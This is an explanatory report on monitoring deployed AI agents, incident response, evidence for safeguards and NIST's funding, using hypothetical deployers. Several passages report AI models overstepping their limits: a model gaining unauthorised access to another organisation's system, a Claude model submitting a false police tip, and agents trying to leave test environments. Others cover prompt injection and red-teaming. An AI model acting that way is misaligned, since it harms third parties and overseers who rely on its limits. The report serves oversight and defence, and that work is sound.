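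Both versions should answer the same questions, because a small test is more informative when the answers can be compared question by question. If the old version gets 12 of 400 questions wrong and the new one gets 22 wrong, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time in two unrelated samples. But suppose both versions got the same 8 questions wrong. Those questions don't help show which version is better. On another 18 questions, only one version was wrong, the new one 14 times and the old one 4 times. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The supplier therefore has fairly good evidence that the new version is worse at its work, however well it does on public benchmarks.

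If the new version passes, the supplier can move 5% of conversations to it for two weeks and keep the old version ready. Both versions must be available during that time, which is the main reason to insist on the notice clause.

### NIST's findings on monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST in March as AI 800-4, collects the problems that organisations meet after release. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in spring 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six kinds. The last column applies them to the energy supplier.

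| Kind | Question | Example for the energy supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Specialists grade a sample of answers every week |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Outages, response times and cost per conversation |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and are its outputs good? | How often customers rephrase a question or ask for a person |
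| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Requests for other customers' accounts |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether disconnection notices contain the required wording |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether moved payment dates push some customers deeper into debt |

Participants often didn't know what to measure and had no trusted standard to consult. Organisations have no reference answers to check live outputs against, so they can't easily tell whether accuracy is falling. Logs are scattered across the systems of several companies. Human reviewers struggle to keep up with growing use, and full monitoring is expensive. Employees also use AI services on personal accounts, which their employer can't see.

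The workshop comments discussed human factors more than the papers did, while the papers discussed security more. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected human factors. That fits the medical-advice study, where the models did well but the people using them did not.

AI 800-4 lists difficulties. It is useful for checking a monitoring plan for gaps, but the supplier has to work out its own thresholds.

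### What to log and which conversations to read

Every conversation needs a single identifier across the chat software, the model, the tools and the email system so that staff can reconstruct what happened. The supplier records the release number, the documents retrieved, each tool request and its result, the filter results and any action an employee takes under that identifier. The agent must not be able to edit the log.

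The supplier should choose conversations for review in several ways, because each provides different information. A random sample gives an estimate of the overall failure rate. Complaints reveal some serious cases but can't replace the sample, because workshop participants warned that customers ignore pop-up surveys or that only unhappy customers reply. Software can search all 50,000 conversations a month for warning signs, such as a payment date moved twice. If it flags 2%, a second LLM can review those 1,000 and pass the worst 100 to specialists.

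The specialists should read some conversations that nothing flagged. If they read 300 of the remaining 49,000 and find no failures, the true failure rate across the 49,000 could still be as high as 1%, or 490 conversations a month. Without that sample, the supplier would learn only about the failures its rules were written to catch.

Simple counts can reveal a change sooner than reading conversations can. Suppose the agent normally passes 8% of about 1,600 daily conversations to staff. Chance moves that share by about 0.7 percentage points from day to day, so an alarm set at 10% would go off by accident only once every year or two. The share also varies with the billing calendar, so the supplier should compare each day with similar days. An alarm doesn't identify the cause, but staff will know which day's conversations to read first.

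### How long detection can take

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to federal, state or local agencies. In one type of case, a model submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, and notified each agency.

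One of the forms was for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police therefore had to wait 81 days, which included the time Anthropic took to notice the false tip and to investigate it.

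Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a more serious incident that took longer to identify. In January 2026, a model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a test. Anthropic did not identify the incident until August, because an earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed the set of records that contained it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the known incidents again and no others as severe.

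Anthropic built these models and held the transcripts, so lack of access doesn't explain the delay. In the January case, the evidence was in records that the first search did not cover. A deployer usually has fewer records and fewer specialists to read them.

Random sampling would not help the energy supplier much with rare events. If the agent does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, there are five cases a month. Specialists who read a random 500 conversations a month, or 1%, would find one only about once in 20 months. Checking the agent's actions finds such cases much faster. The agent can take only a few kinds of action, and software can compare the recipient of every email with the customer's file before the email is sent.

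The delays also affect how long the supplier should keep its logs. If it deletes everything after 90 days, it will have no record of what caused a fault that surfaces after seven months. Because full conversations contain personal details, the supplier could keep the compact record of actions for two years and the full text for only a few months, with an exception for anything under investigation.

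Outsiders may notice a bad message first, but they can report it only if they can tell where it came from. Rao and colleagues note that identifiers for agents are not yet standardised. In the meantime, the supplier can put its own name and a contact address in everything the agent sends.

### The ten practices for agent incidents

In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST's CAISI, the National Security Agency and CISA) issued guidance on incidents in which AI models leave their test environments and reach real organisations. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, connects the guidance with a summer in which several AI companies reported such incidents.

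NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. The agencies also want organisations to track near misses.

They wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and add that the practices "may also apply to deployers" of such agents. In its own announcement, the NSA (2026) went further. It warned that these incidents can happen in deployment too, and strongly encouraged all organisations that use the technology to adopt the practices. The agencies do not sort the ten by audience. For a deployer whose agent can act on real accounts, a reasonable sorting would be this:

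| Practice | Does it apply to a deployer? | For the energy supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Yes, apart from protecting model weights it doesn't hold | Access only to what the task needs; a list of permitted destinations |
| 2. Readiness of staff | Yes | A severity scale, drills and an address for reports from outsiders |
| 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Yes, for actions and outputs | Checks on every email and payment change |
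| 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Yes | Planted violations that the monitors should catch |
| 5. Evidence | Partly; the developer holds some of it | Its own logs, and a contract clause for the rest |
| 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Yes | Blocked actions, disabled tools, an off switch |
| 7. Stronger containment before a restart | Yes for the tools; only the developer can correct the model | Repeated tests of whatever failed |
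| 8. Coordination with affected parties | Yes, since it knows the customers | Calls to affected households |
| 9. Notice to government | Depends on the sector and the severity | Existing duties to report data breaches and to its regulator |
| 10. Public information | Partly, in agreement with the developer | A short account of serious incidents |

Under the first practice, the agencies advise organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit badly configured systems. For the supplier, an old administrator account left open on the billing system is therefore a risk even if no instruction mentions it. A chatbot that can only answer questions needs far less of this precaution, because it has few ways to act.

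Johnson reports that the guidance also warns against relying only on other AI systems to monitor an agent. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that leading developers did almost that because of the volume of data. At 50,000 conversations a month, the supplier has less reason to do the same.

The definition of a control incident leaves gaps. If an attacker plants instructions in an email and the agent obeys them, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it falls under ordinary cybersecurity response. The general guide for that response is SP 800-61, which NIST (2025) last revised in April 2025. NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, describe plans to update those practices for attacks on AI and to develop recommendations on misuse and malfunction, particularly where national security or public safety is at stake.

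NIST held a workshop in May and published the report in November as IR 8621. The report confirmed that the update to SP 800-61 is still to be done, along with possible new resources to help model developers prepare and better sharing of incident information, so deployers will wait some time for official instructions. An agent that gives thousands of customers the wrong tariff, with no attacker and no forbidden action, may fit neither stream well. The supplier needs its own procedure for such incidents because they are the kind it is most likely to have.

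### When to switch the system off

The agencies recommend a written policy that matches responses to defined scenarios, enforced by software because it can respond faster than staff. If a fault starts at six on a Friday evening, the supplier's agent will have handled about 4,100 conversations before staff return at eight on Monday morning.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic stop from the company's own testing. When a classifier detects an attempt to leave the test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The supplier can set similar stops with simple rules. An email to an address outside the customer's file would end that conversation and alert the duty manager. A confirmed action outside the agent's task would disable all its tools, but the assistant could still answer questions. If the logs stopped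 or an unknown model version appeared, the whole system would shut down, because nobody could tell what it was doing.

The supplier should also plan how it will respond to a warning from the developer. If the developer reports that the same version took harmful actions elsewhere, the supplier can restrict the agent to reading accounts until more is known, without waiting for a failure of its own.

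Restarting deserves more care than stopping, because a hasty restart can repeat the harm, while a needless stop interrupts service for a few hours. According to Johnson, under the guidance senior executives should help decide whether to pause or restart, after staff have told them the relevant risks.

Switching the agent off is the one control that needs nothing from the developer, but it works only if customers can get help another way. The telephone team may be able to take 400 calls a day, a quarter of the agent's normal load, so the supplier has to decide in advance that calls about disconnection and gas safety come first. It also has to practise moving customers to the telephone team at a busy time of year.

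## Which safeguards have been shown to reduce harm

The energy supplier could have its agent answer only from the tariff documents, filter the agent's messages, cut its permissions, pay specialists to review its work, or hire people to attack the agent. The supplier can't afford to do all of this well, and the Generative AI Profile doesn't rank its suggested actions by how much harm each one prevents.

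Agencies and consultants often call such measures best practices. A measure deserves the name if a deployer can find out five things about it:

- the risk it reduces, described precisely enough to count;
- the setting in which somebody tested it, including the task and the users;
- the size of the effect, compared with the same system without it;
- the cost in money, time and useful answers lost;
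- the conditions under which it stops working.

"Use human oversight" supplies none of these. A useful version for the county benefits office might state that making caseworkers open the manual passage lowers wrong advice from 9 to 4 per 1,000 questions, adds 40 seconds to each question, and fails when the manual is out of date. (The numbers are invented.)

The comparison takes the most work. To test whether a safeguard halves a failure rate of 1%, the supplier would randomly assign conversations to the assistant with or without the safeguard. It would need about 4,700 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The supplier gets enough traffic in a week, but specialists would need about 156 hours to grade it at a minute per conversation. The benefits office, with 400 questions a week, would need more than five months to collect enough. Small organisations therefore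 depend on other people's studies and have to judge how closely each study's setting resembles their own.

A safeguard's drawbacks are easy to miss because they often appear in a different quality from the one it improves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes studies in which training methods that improved one quality consistently made others worse, such as improving safety but reducing accuracy.

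### Answers from retrieved documents

Many deployers try to reduce confabulation as the benefits office does, by having the model answer from retrieved passages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

*When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) shows how much the quality of a report depends on the search. Researchers tested a system that writes chest X-ray reports, with 100 cases under each of three conditions. They scored the reports by clinical F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and rises when a report contains more of the true findings and fewer false ones.

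| Condition | Clinical F1 | Rate of copying from retrieved reports | Rate of hallucinations traced to retrieved reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 0.201 | 0% | 0% |
| Image and relevant reports | 0.402 | 91% | 76% |
| Image and mismatched reports | 0.043 | 100% | 98% |

Relevant reports doubled the score, and in 55 of the 100 cases they supplied a true finding the system had missed when given only the image. But the system copied almost everything it received, including findings that were wrong for the patient. Accidental overlap would produce a rate of only 18% in the last column.

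If the overall score is a weighted average of the scores with matched and mismatched reports, retrieval stops helping once about 56% of searches return mismatched reports. With 20% mismatched, the score would be about 0.33, still well above the score for the image alone. A deployer therefore needs to know how often its own search returns the wrong passage. In the benefits office, a typical mismatch would be last year's income limits, which look just as authoritative as this year's.

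The effect of retrieval also depends on the model. *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (2026) tested three models on producing structured cancer records. Retrieval improved one model's output and had no measurable effect on another's. The third model could no longer keep to the required format, and its output collapsed. An organisation that changes its model should therefore repeat its retrieval tests.

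Researchers know less about which search method to choose. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that very few studies compare several methods within one controlled biomedical system and report margins of error. It compares five methods on 250 questions. At an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so the test can miss modest differences. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) cites earlier work in which the gains varied widely with the document collection and the search method.

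These were all laboratory experiments, and evidence on commercial products is less favourable. *SoK* (2026), a review of retrieval in AI agents, cites tests in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated up to 33% of the time, despite their vendors' claims. The figure shows how much risk can remain but not how much retrieval removed, because there is no comparison with the same tools without retrieval. The review gives several causes: a passage may be on the right subject but lack the needed fact, documents may conflict, or the model may overlook material in the middle of a long text. An agent can also base its next search on a false statement from the previous step, which makes the error harder to remove.

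Language models can still add false information when a search finds the right document. On a public leaderboard that Stanford HAI describes, the 15 best models were given news articles to summarise, and each added false information to between 1.8% and 5.4% of its summaries.

The benefits office has good reason to use retrieval because its rules are in a manual that staff keep up to date. It should grade the search separately from the answers and let the assistant say that it found nothing.

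### Filters on inputs and outputs

Some output filters block bad answers, and others try to repair them. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares several ways to repair answers containing claims that the source documents don't support. The simplest method deletes the claim, and the most flexible can rewrite it. Three LLMs then judged how many answers still contained hallucinations.

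| LLM judge | Fall in hallucinated answers after flexible repair | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.4 percentage points | 25.2 to 31.6 |
| Llama | 20.9 percentage points | 17.9 to 23.8 |
| Gemma | 1.5 percentage points | 0.6 to 2.5 |

Each judge's margin of error is about three points or less, but their results differ by 27 points. More test questions would narrow the margins but not resolve the disagreement. Gemma may have flagged few answers initially, leaving little room for a reduction, or the judges may apply different criteria for hallucination. According to the cardiology study, if researchers treat an LLM checker's verdicts as the truth, its errors carry over unnoticed into every later figure. A buyer who sees "28 points" in a vendor's brochure should ask which model judged the answers and whether people checked its verdicts.

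Repair can also lose content. Deletion left fewer hallucinations than rewriting according to all three judges, but it also removed true content. In one example, deletion removed a whole claim that combined an unsupported date with a supported detail. In another, a filter that substitutes sentences from the source replaced a claim about ambience with a sentence about the menu, which the automatic measure scored as retained content.

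A filter can check mechanically whether an answer contradicts the benefits manual, but judging an answer that goes beyond the manual takes wider evidence or an expert.

How well a model avoids harmful content in ordinary use is a poor guide to how well it does so under attack. Several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with ordinary prompts. Stanford HAI reports that safety fell for every model tested when the prompts were written to defeat the safeguards. The benchmark rates the whole system's behaviour, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a separate filter.

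In July 2025 xAI updated its chatbot Grok in a way that relaxed its safety filters, and users soon shared antisemitic and violent answers, including praise for Hitler. The company removed the content and temporarily stopped Grok's text replies. The timing suggests that the filters had been preventing harm, but nobody published a count of harmful answers before and after the update, and the update may have changed other things too.

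### Limits on tools

A limit on a model's tools needs less statistical evidence, because ordinary software enforces it and staff can confirm it from the code and a few tests. It also works when the model follows an attacker's instructions. Defences that rely on a model or filter to recognise prompt injection are less dependable, since they generally make known attacks less successful but do worse against attackers who adapt.

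The code doesn't show how much useful work the limit prevents or how much harm remains possible within it. The supplier can estimate the first by replaying its log. Suppose the agent sent 6,000 emails last month, and a new rule would allow only addresses in the customer's file. The rule would have stopped 90 emails. Staff read them and find that 6 were mistakes and 84 went to people whom the customer had asked the supplier to contact, such as relatives and debt advisers. The supplier can now decide whether preventing 6 misdirected emails is worth 84 interruptions, or add a way for customers to register an adviser, which would remove most of the cost. (These numbers are also invented.)

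A replay covers only what the agent attempted last month, so it may miss other routes the agent tries when it meets a new restriction. Any useful permission also leaves some harm possible. For example, an agent that can change payment dates can move the correct customer's payment to the wrong day.

NIST's draft taxonomy, published in November 2026, focuses on attacks on agents and the matching mitigations. It gives security teams common names for both, which would make studies easier to compare. The taxonomy only classifies defences, so deployers still need measurements to know how well each one works.

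### Human review

Many organisations rely on people to catch a model's errors, but reviewers can also introduce errors of their own. If the assistant is wrong on a share *e* of questions, reviewers catch a share *d* of the wrong answers, and they spoil a share *f* of the right ones, the error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The benefits office's assistant is wrong on 0.94% of questions, and caseworkers catch 80% of those errors. The office assumed that caseworkers never replace a right answer with a wrong one, which gave a final error rate of about 1 in 530. If they did so for 1 in 1,000 right answers, the rate would be about 1 in 350, above the office's limit of 1 in 500. If they did so for more than about 1 in 130, applicants would get better advice without the review. A more accurate assistant makes this problem worse, because caseworkers have fewer errors to catch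 but can still change right answers by mistake.

The medical-advice experiment described earlier shows how much people can lose between a model's answer and their own decision, though its participants were members of the public, not trained reviewers. The best evidence from real use concerns the opposite arrangement in the Nairobi clinics, where an LLM checked clinicians' work and diagnostic errors fell by 16%. That study specifies the errors and the setting, has a comparison group, and identifies the effort to get clinicians to use the tool as a condition for success. It supports using a model to check people's work, but doesn't show that people are good at checking a model's.

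The case for human review is stronger when reviewers have information that the model lacks. For example, a caseworker may know that an applicant has just moved out of a partner's home, which is not in any manual or case file. An office could therefore direct review to such cases, and plant errors to test whether reviewers catch any during routine approval.

### Red-teaming

Red-teaming reduces harm only if somebody repairs the faults it finds. OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 is an early example of doing both. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, reports in *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* that OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to look for failures, then trained the model on human ratings to make unwanted answers rarer.

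OpenAI reported a significant reduction in unwanted behaviour, but this came from testing and retraining together, so it is unclear how much the testers contributed. The released model still had known faults. For instance, it would write a program that calculated attractiveness from gender and race. The Alignment Research Center, which tested the model for dangerous abilities, called its own testing insufficient. Aviv Ovadya, another tester, concluded that "red teaming alone is not enough" and suggested also using the model to build defences for the institutions it might harm.

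When red-teaming finds a problem, a deployer that can't retrain its model has to fix it elsewhere in the system, which takes time. Red-teaming is therefore of little use to a company that has already decided to launch and has no time for fixes.

Two teams that work separately can estimate how many faults both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 faults in the supplier's agent and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so its 10 are probably about half of all the faults, or about 20 in total. Together the teams found 16, so about 4 remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. If both teams try the same well-known attacks, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

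### Evidence a deployer can collect

An organisation that finds no study in a similar setting can run small comparisons of its own.

| Safeguard | Comparison | What to count | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | The same questions with no passage, with the search's own result and with the right passage | Wrong answers; searches that return the wrong passage | A new edition of the manual, or a change of model |
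| Output filter | Answers before and after filtering, graded by people who don't know which is which | Bad answers stopped; good answers damaged | A language or subject missing from the test |
| Tool limit | A month's log of actions, replayed under the new limit | Mistakes blocked; useful actions blocked | Staff grant more and more exceptions |
| Human review | Planted errors, mixed with answers known to be right | Errors caught; right answers spoiled; time spent | Approvals become faster and catch fewer errors |
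| Red-teaming | Two teams that don't share notes | Faults found by one team or both; faults that first appear in use | The list of unrepaired faults grows |

The first row separates search errors from the assistant's own errors, which a single error rate would combine. If the assistant does well when given the right passage but badly when given the search's result, staff should repair the search. If it does badly with both, a better search won't help.

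### Whether the framework itself reduces harm

The safeguards are only part of what NIST recommends, and an organisation might benefit from the whole framework even if nobody can isolate the effect of one action. NIST wrote in *Effectiveness of the AI RMF*, a section of version 1.0 (2023), that evaluations of effectiveness "will be part of future NIST activities" and would include ways to measure real improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems. It also encouraged organisations to check periodically whether the framework had improved how they manage risk.

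In the roadmap it published with the framework, NIST planned to evaluate the framework with programme evaluation experts and users, and to develop case studies covering resources, time and effectiveness. The results would contribute to later versions, but NIST's involvement would depend partly on available resources. NIST has since drafted version 2.0, apparently without first publishing an evaluation of version 1.0.

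The framework's effect on harm would be hard to measure even with funding. Organisations choose whether to use it, and those that do probably had more staff and more cautious managers to begin with. If they report fewer failures, that caution may be the cause. They may also report more failures because they look harder for them. NIST still lists the sharing of incident information as future work, so there is no common record from which to count harms.

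The framework's expected benefits would be of limited help to an evaluator. NIST lists nine, including better documentation, explicit decisions on whether to deploy, a stronger organisational culture and greater capacity for testing. All nine concern how an organisation works, not whether fewer people are harmed, so an organisation could achieve them all and still not know whether its customers were any safer.

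FAS met a similar difficulty in 2023 when it compared GPT-4's release with the framework. It matched OpenAI's steps to the framework's functions, though it did not suggest that OpenAI had used the framework. Choosing areas for the testers to investigate was a form of Map, red-teaming and internal tests were Measure, and the retraining was Manage. But FAS found no metric in NIST's guidance for deciding whether those steps were adequate. For example, NIST advised developers to evaluate the costs of failure "regularly" without defining how often that is or which costs are too high. FAS asked NIST for more concrete metrics and asked Congress to fund them.

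### What organisations report about themselves

There are surveys but no evaluation. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covers about 500 organisations surveyed between December 2025 and January 2026. Stanford HAI, which worked on the survey with McKinsey, reports that 33% named NIST's framework as an influence on their decisions about responsible AI, compared with 36% for ISO/IEC 42001 and 60% for the EU's data protection law. An organisation could name the framework as an influence whether it had built a complete programme around it or someone there had only read it.

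McKinsey scores each organisation's maturity on four levels. At level 2 an organisation is still integrating its practices, and at level 3 it has all the necessary ones in place. The average score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year. Organisations with clear ownership of responsible AI averaged up to 2.6, and those without it averaged 1.8. The score's definition may partly explain this difference, since governance is one of the five things it measures. The survey also covers unintended actions by AI systems, a risk that the Generative AI Profile leaves out. 44% of organisations considered this risk relevant to them, but only 29% were working to reduce it.

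A quarter of respondents said their policies had reduced the number of AI incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. The 25% measures how many people believe their policies work. In the earlier survey, only 8% of organisations reported any incident and another 3% didn't know, so at most 11% had incidents to reduce. The percentages may differ because respondents were thinking of smaller events or of what would have happened without the policies, or because the two surveys reached different organisations.

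The share of organisations with an incident was still 8% in the later survey, but the proportion of those with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. In a sample of about 500, 8% is only about 40 organisations, so the 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Organisations may also miscount incidents. In a poll by ISACA (2026), an association of auditors and security professionals, only 43% of respondents had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, and 27% had little or no confidence. Public records show a clearer rise. The AI Incident Database, which collects reported cases of harm and near misses, lists 362 for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. Wider use of AI or more press coverage could explain that increase, so it is no better a test of the framework than the survey.

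Survey results also differ on basic facts. In McKinsey's sample, 11% of organisations had no responsible AI policies. In ISACA's poll of more than 3,400 professionals, 25% reported no active AI policy, and only 38% reported a formal, comprehensive one. McKinsey surveyed people responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment, and companies that employ such people are more likely to have policies. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) concludes that AI governance "has proved its value to organizations". IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, produced it with Credo AI, which sells governance software. The report's finding that 77% of organisations are working on AI governance shows demand for such work, not its effect.

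Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) were much less positive in *Evolving AI Risk Management*. They described companies' use of recommended practices as sporadic and selective at best, and warned that weak programmes could make harmful practices look legitimate. They proposed a maturity model, based on NIST's framework, for assessing how well an organisation manages AI risk. A maturity score can expose a company that does nothing, but it is less useful for identifying one that performs every step badly, especially if the company grades itself.

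The City of San José (2023) graded its own AI governance on all of the framework's 72 subcategories, from 1 for no action to 4 for an established practice that keeps improving. It averaged 2.8 for Map, 2.3 for Govern and for Manage, and 1.7 for Measure. The Measure score was low partly because the city bought most of its AI systems, while many of the subcategories concern development.

The exercise led the City of San José to plan a citywide AI policy, regular staff training, more feedback from users and a search for an outside partner to help evaluate systems in use. Staff found the process "overly tedious and time-consuming", and gave nearly the same grades and comments for subcategories such as MEASURE 1.1 and MEASURE 2.2 because they could see little practical difference between them. The city recommended a shorter list. Its report is good evidence that the framework can help an organisation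 find gaps, but it can't show that residents were better off because it has no count of errors or complaints before and after the exercise.

### 2,206 proposals

Many safeguards have been proposed, but evidence that they work is scarce. By December 2025, Lacarriere, Slattery and colleagues (2025) had collected 831 measures for reducing AI risk from 13 frameworks. The enlarged collection, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, has 2,206 measures from 47 documents, about half of them published in 2025. The team screened more than 12,000 records and asked 104 experts for further suggestions. It used an LLM to help classify each measure by who should act, at what stage and against which risk, and human reviewers checked the classifications.

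The MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions that the collection shows what people propose, not which measures organisations use or how well they work. The collection also favours general advice, because its inclusion rules exclude documents about a single sector, type of system or risk, such as a guide to LLM assistants in benefits offices. Those documents are the most likely to describe a setting precisely enough to test.

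A measure that appears in many of the documents is popular, but that isn't independent confirmation, because people who write frameworks read earlier ones. The Generative AI Profile is one of the 47 documents, so a deployer that finds one of NIST's suggested actions in the collection may be seeing the same suggestion again.

The collection is still useful for finding options an organisation hadn't considered. It also proposes a reporting standard, PRIMER, for describing measures consistently. If researchers adopted PRIMER and also reported each measure's cost and measured effect, a deployer could begin to compare the measures.

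*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems where scientists lack consensus, problems where AI doesn't fit established risk management, and problems where people agree on what to do but do it poorly. These categories can help determine which gaps in the evidence should delay a decision. Unrestricted lookup tools are a problem of poor implementation, so the supplier can restrict its own this week without another study. LLM judges disagree about repaired answers, which is a scientific problem the supplier can't settle. But the supplier can have its billing specialists grade a few hundred repaired answers before paying for the filter.

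## Whose research shapes the guidance when NIST is short of money

Most deployers can't afford to test every safeguard themselves, so they rely on other people's research, which often reaches them through NIST's guidance. NIST can't test everything either, so companies, universities, think tanks and people who answer its requests for comment supply much of the evidence. A tight budget could give these outsiders more influence over what the guidance covers.

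### Ten million dollars a year

CAISSI, the NIST office that tests advanced models, began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and gave it its present name in autumn 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, AISI. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki page, gives the same figure for the office's first budget, in March 2024.

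Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It puts AISI's funding at almost six times that amount and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing time.

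Congress has been more generous to NIST as a whole. For fiscal year 2026 the administration asked for a cut of $325 million, but a House panel proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, as MeriTalk reported. The final agreement gave NIST $1.85 billion. According to Federal Budget IQ, it set aside "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, but only "up to" $10 million for the centre, which tests models. The full $10 million would be about half a percent of NIST's money.

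A House bill would cut funding for NIST's research programmes by $119 million, or about 14%, to $725 million in fiscal year 2027, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the White House's senior science adviser expects overall federal research funding to decline in 2027.

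### Changes of director and fewer published tests

The centre has also lost staff, though the Associated Press gives no number. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July. A Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment was interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited press reports that the White House had forced both directors out. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has run the centre since Fall resigned.

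Fall was director for about three months, the same length of time the public has to comment on the centre's draft about uplift studies. A director with that tenure could approve a draft and leave before the comment period ended.

In June, officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report citing unnamed sources. Two reports on Chinese models still appeared in July: CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, and later that month UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In late 2024 the same two institutes had published tests of American models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By November 2026, the Associated Press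 described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

The loss matters to deployers because they get no comparison from their own government when choosing between two new American models. A company thinking of downloading GLM-5.2, by contrast, could learn from the July report that the model's overall capabilities resembled those of GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025, and that its safeguards had performed unevenly.

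The centre still issues guidance. In October and November it released the practices for agent incidents, and NIST opened the uplift draft for comment. But guidance on testing is easier to judge alongside test results, and for recent models outsiders often can't find out whether a method the centre recommends revealed any problems when the centre used it.

### What NIST can still test itself

A small agency probably runs fewer of its own tests. Transformer found some support for this in the documents that companies publish with new models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. The centre may, however, have reported its findings privately.

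Studies with people are expensive. If NIST repeated the eight-week laboratory trial described earlier and paid 150 novices $20 an hour for 20 hours a week, their wages would come to $480,000, nearly 5% of the centre's annual budget. NIST would also have to pay for a laboratory and supervision. The trial would cover one kind of misuse, and developers would probably release better models before NIST published the results.

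NIST still analyses public benchmarks and runs the AI Technology Evaluation programme, which Kelley described in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Analysing answers to existing questions is much cheaper than recruiting people, so a tight budget may push NIST towards evidence that software can collect. That evidence is weakest on how people use a model's answers.

### Comments, workshops and the consortium

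NIST relies heavily on outsiders for evidence it doesn't collect itself, as in the workshops behind its reports on monitoring and incident management. For the draft taxonomy of attacks, NIST used a literature review, conversations with experts and research by its own staff. The AI Safety Institute started a consortium, which had more than 280 member organisations by December 2024, according to the EA Crux Project.

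This doesn't prove that lack of money is the reason. NIST consulted widely on version 1.0 of the framework before the centre existed, and it writes standards for other technologies in a similar way. Even with a much larger budget, it would need to ask banks how they monitor their models.

Funding affects whether NIST can check what people tell it, such as the monitoring workshops' warning about unrepresentative customer surveys. With enough staff, NIST could measure the bias by telephoning a random sample of customers who hadn't responded. Otherwise it can only record the warning, which readers may mistake for a finding.

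### The House letter and RAND

In December 2023, when the AI Safety Institute was a few weeks old, leading members of the House Science Committee from both parties objected to how NIST was choosing its research partners. The Politico article *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, from that month, describes their letter and a planned partnership with the RAND Corporation. RAND is a large think tank with ties to technology billionaires and to effective altruism, a movement that has heavily funded research on AI risk.

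The lawmakers objected that NIST planned to give grants for AI safety research without having announced a competition, so other researchers couldn't apply and the public couldn't see why NIST preferred one group. They also doubted the quality of the field. They wrote that outside groups often "hide behind secrecy", and worried that researchers mostly cited each other and did not revise their work in response to expert criticism.

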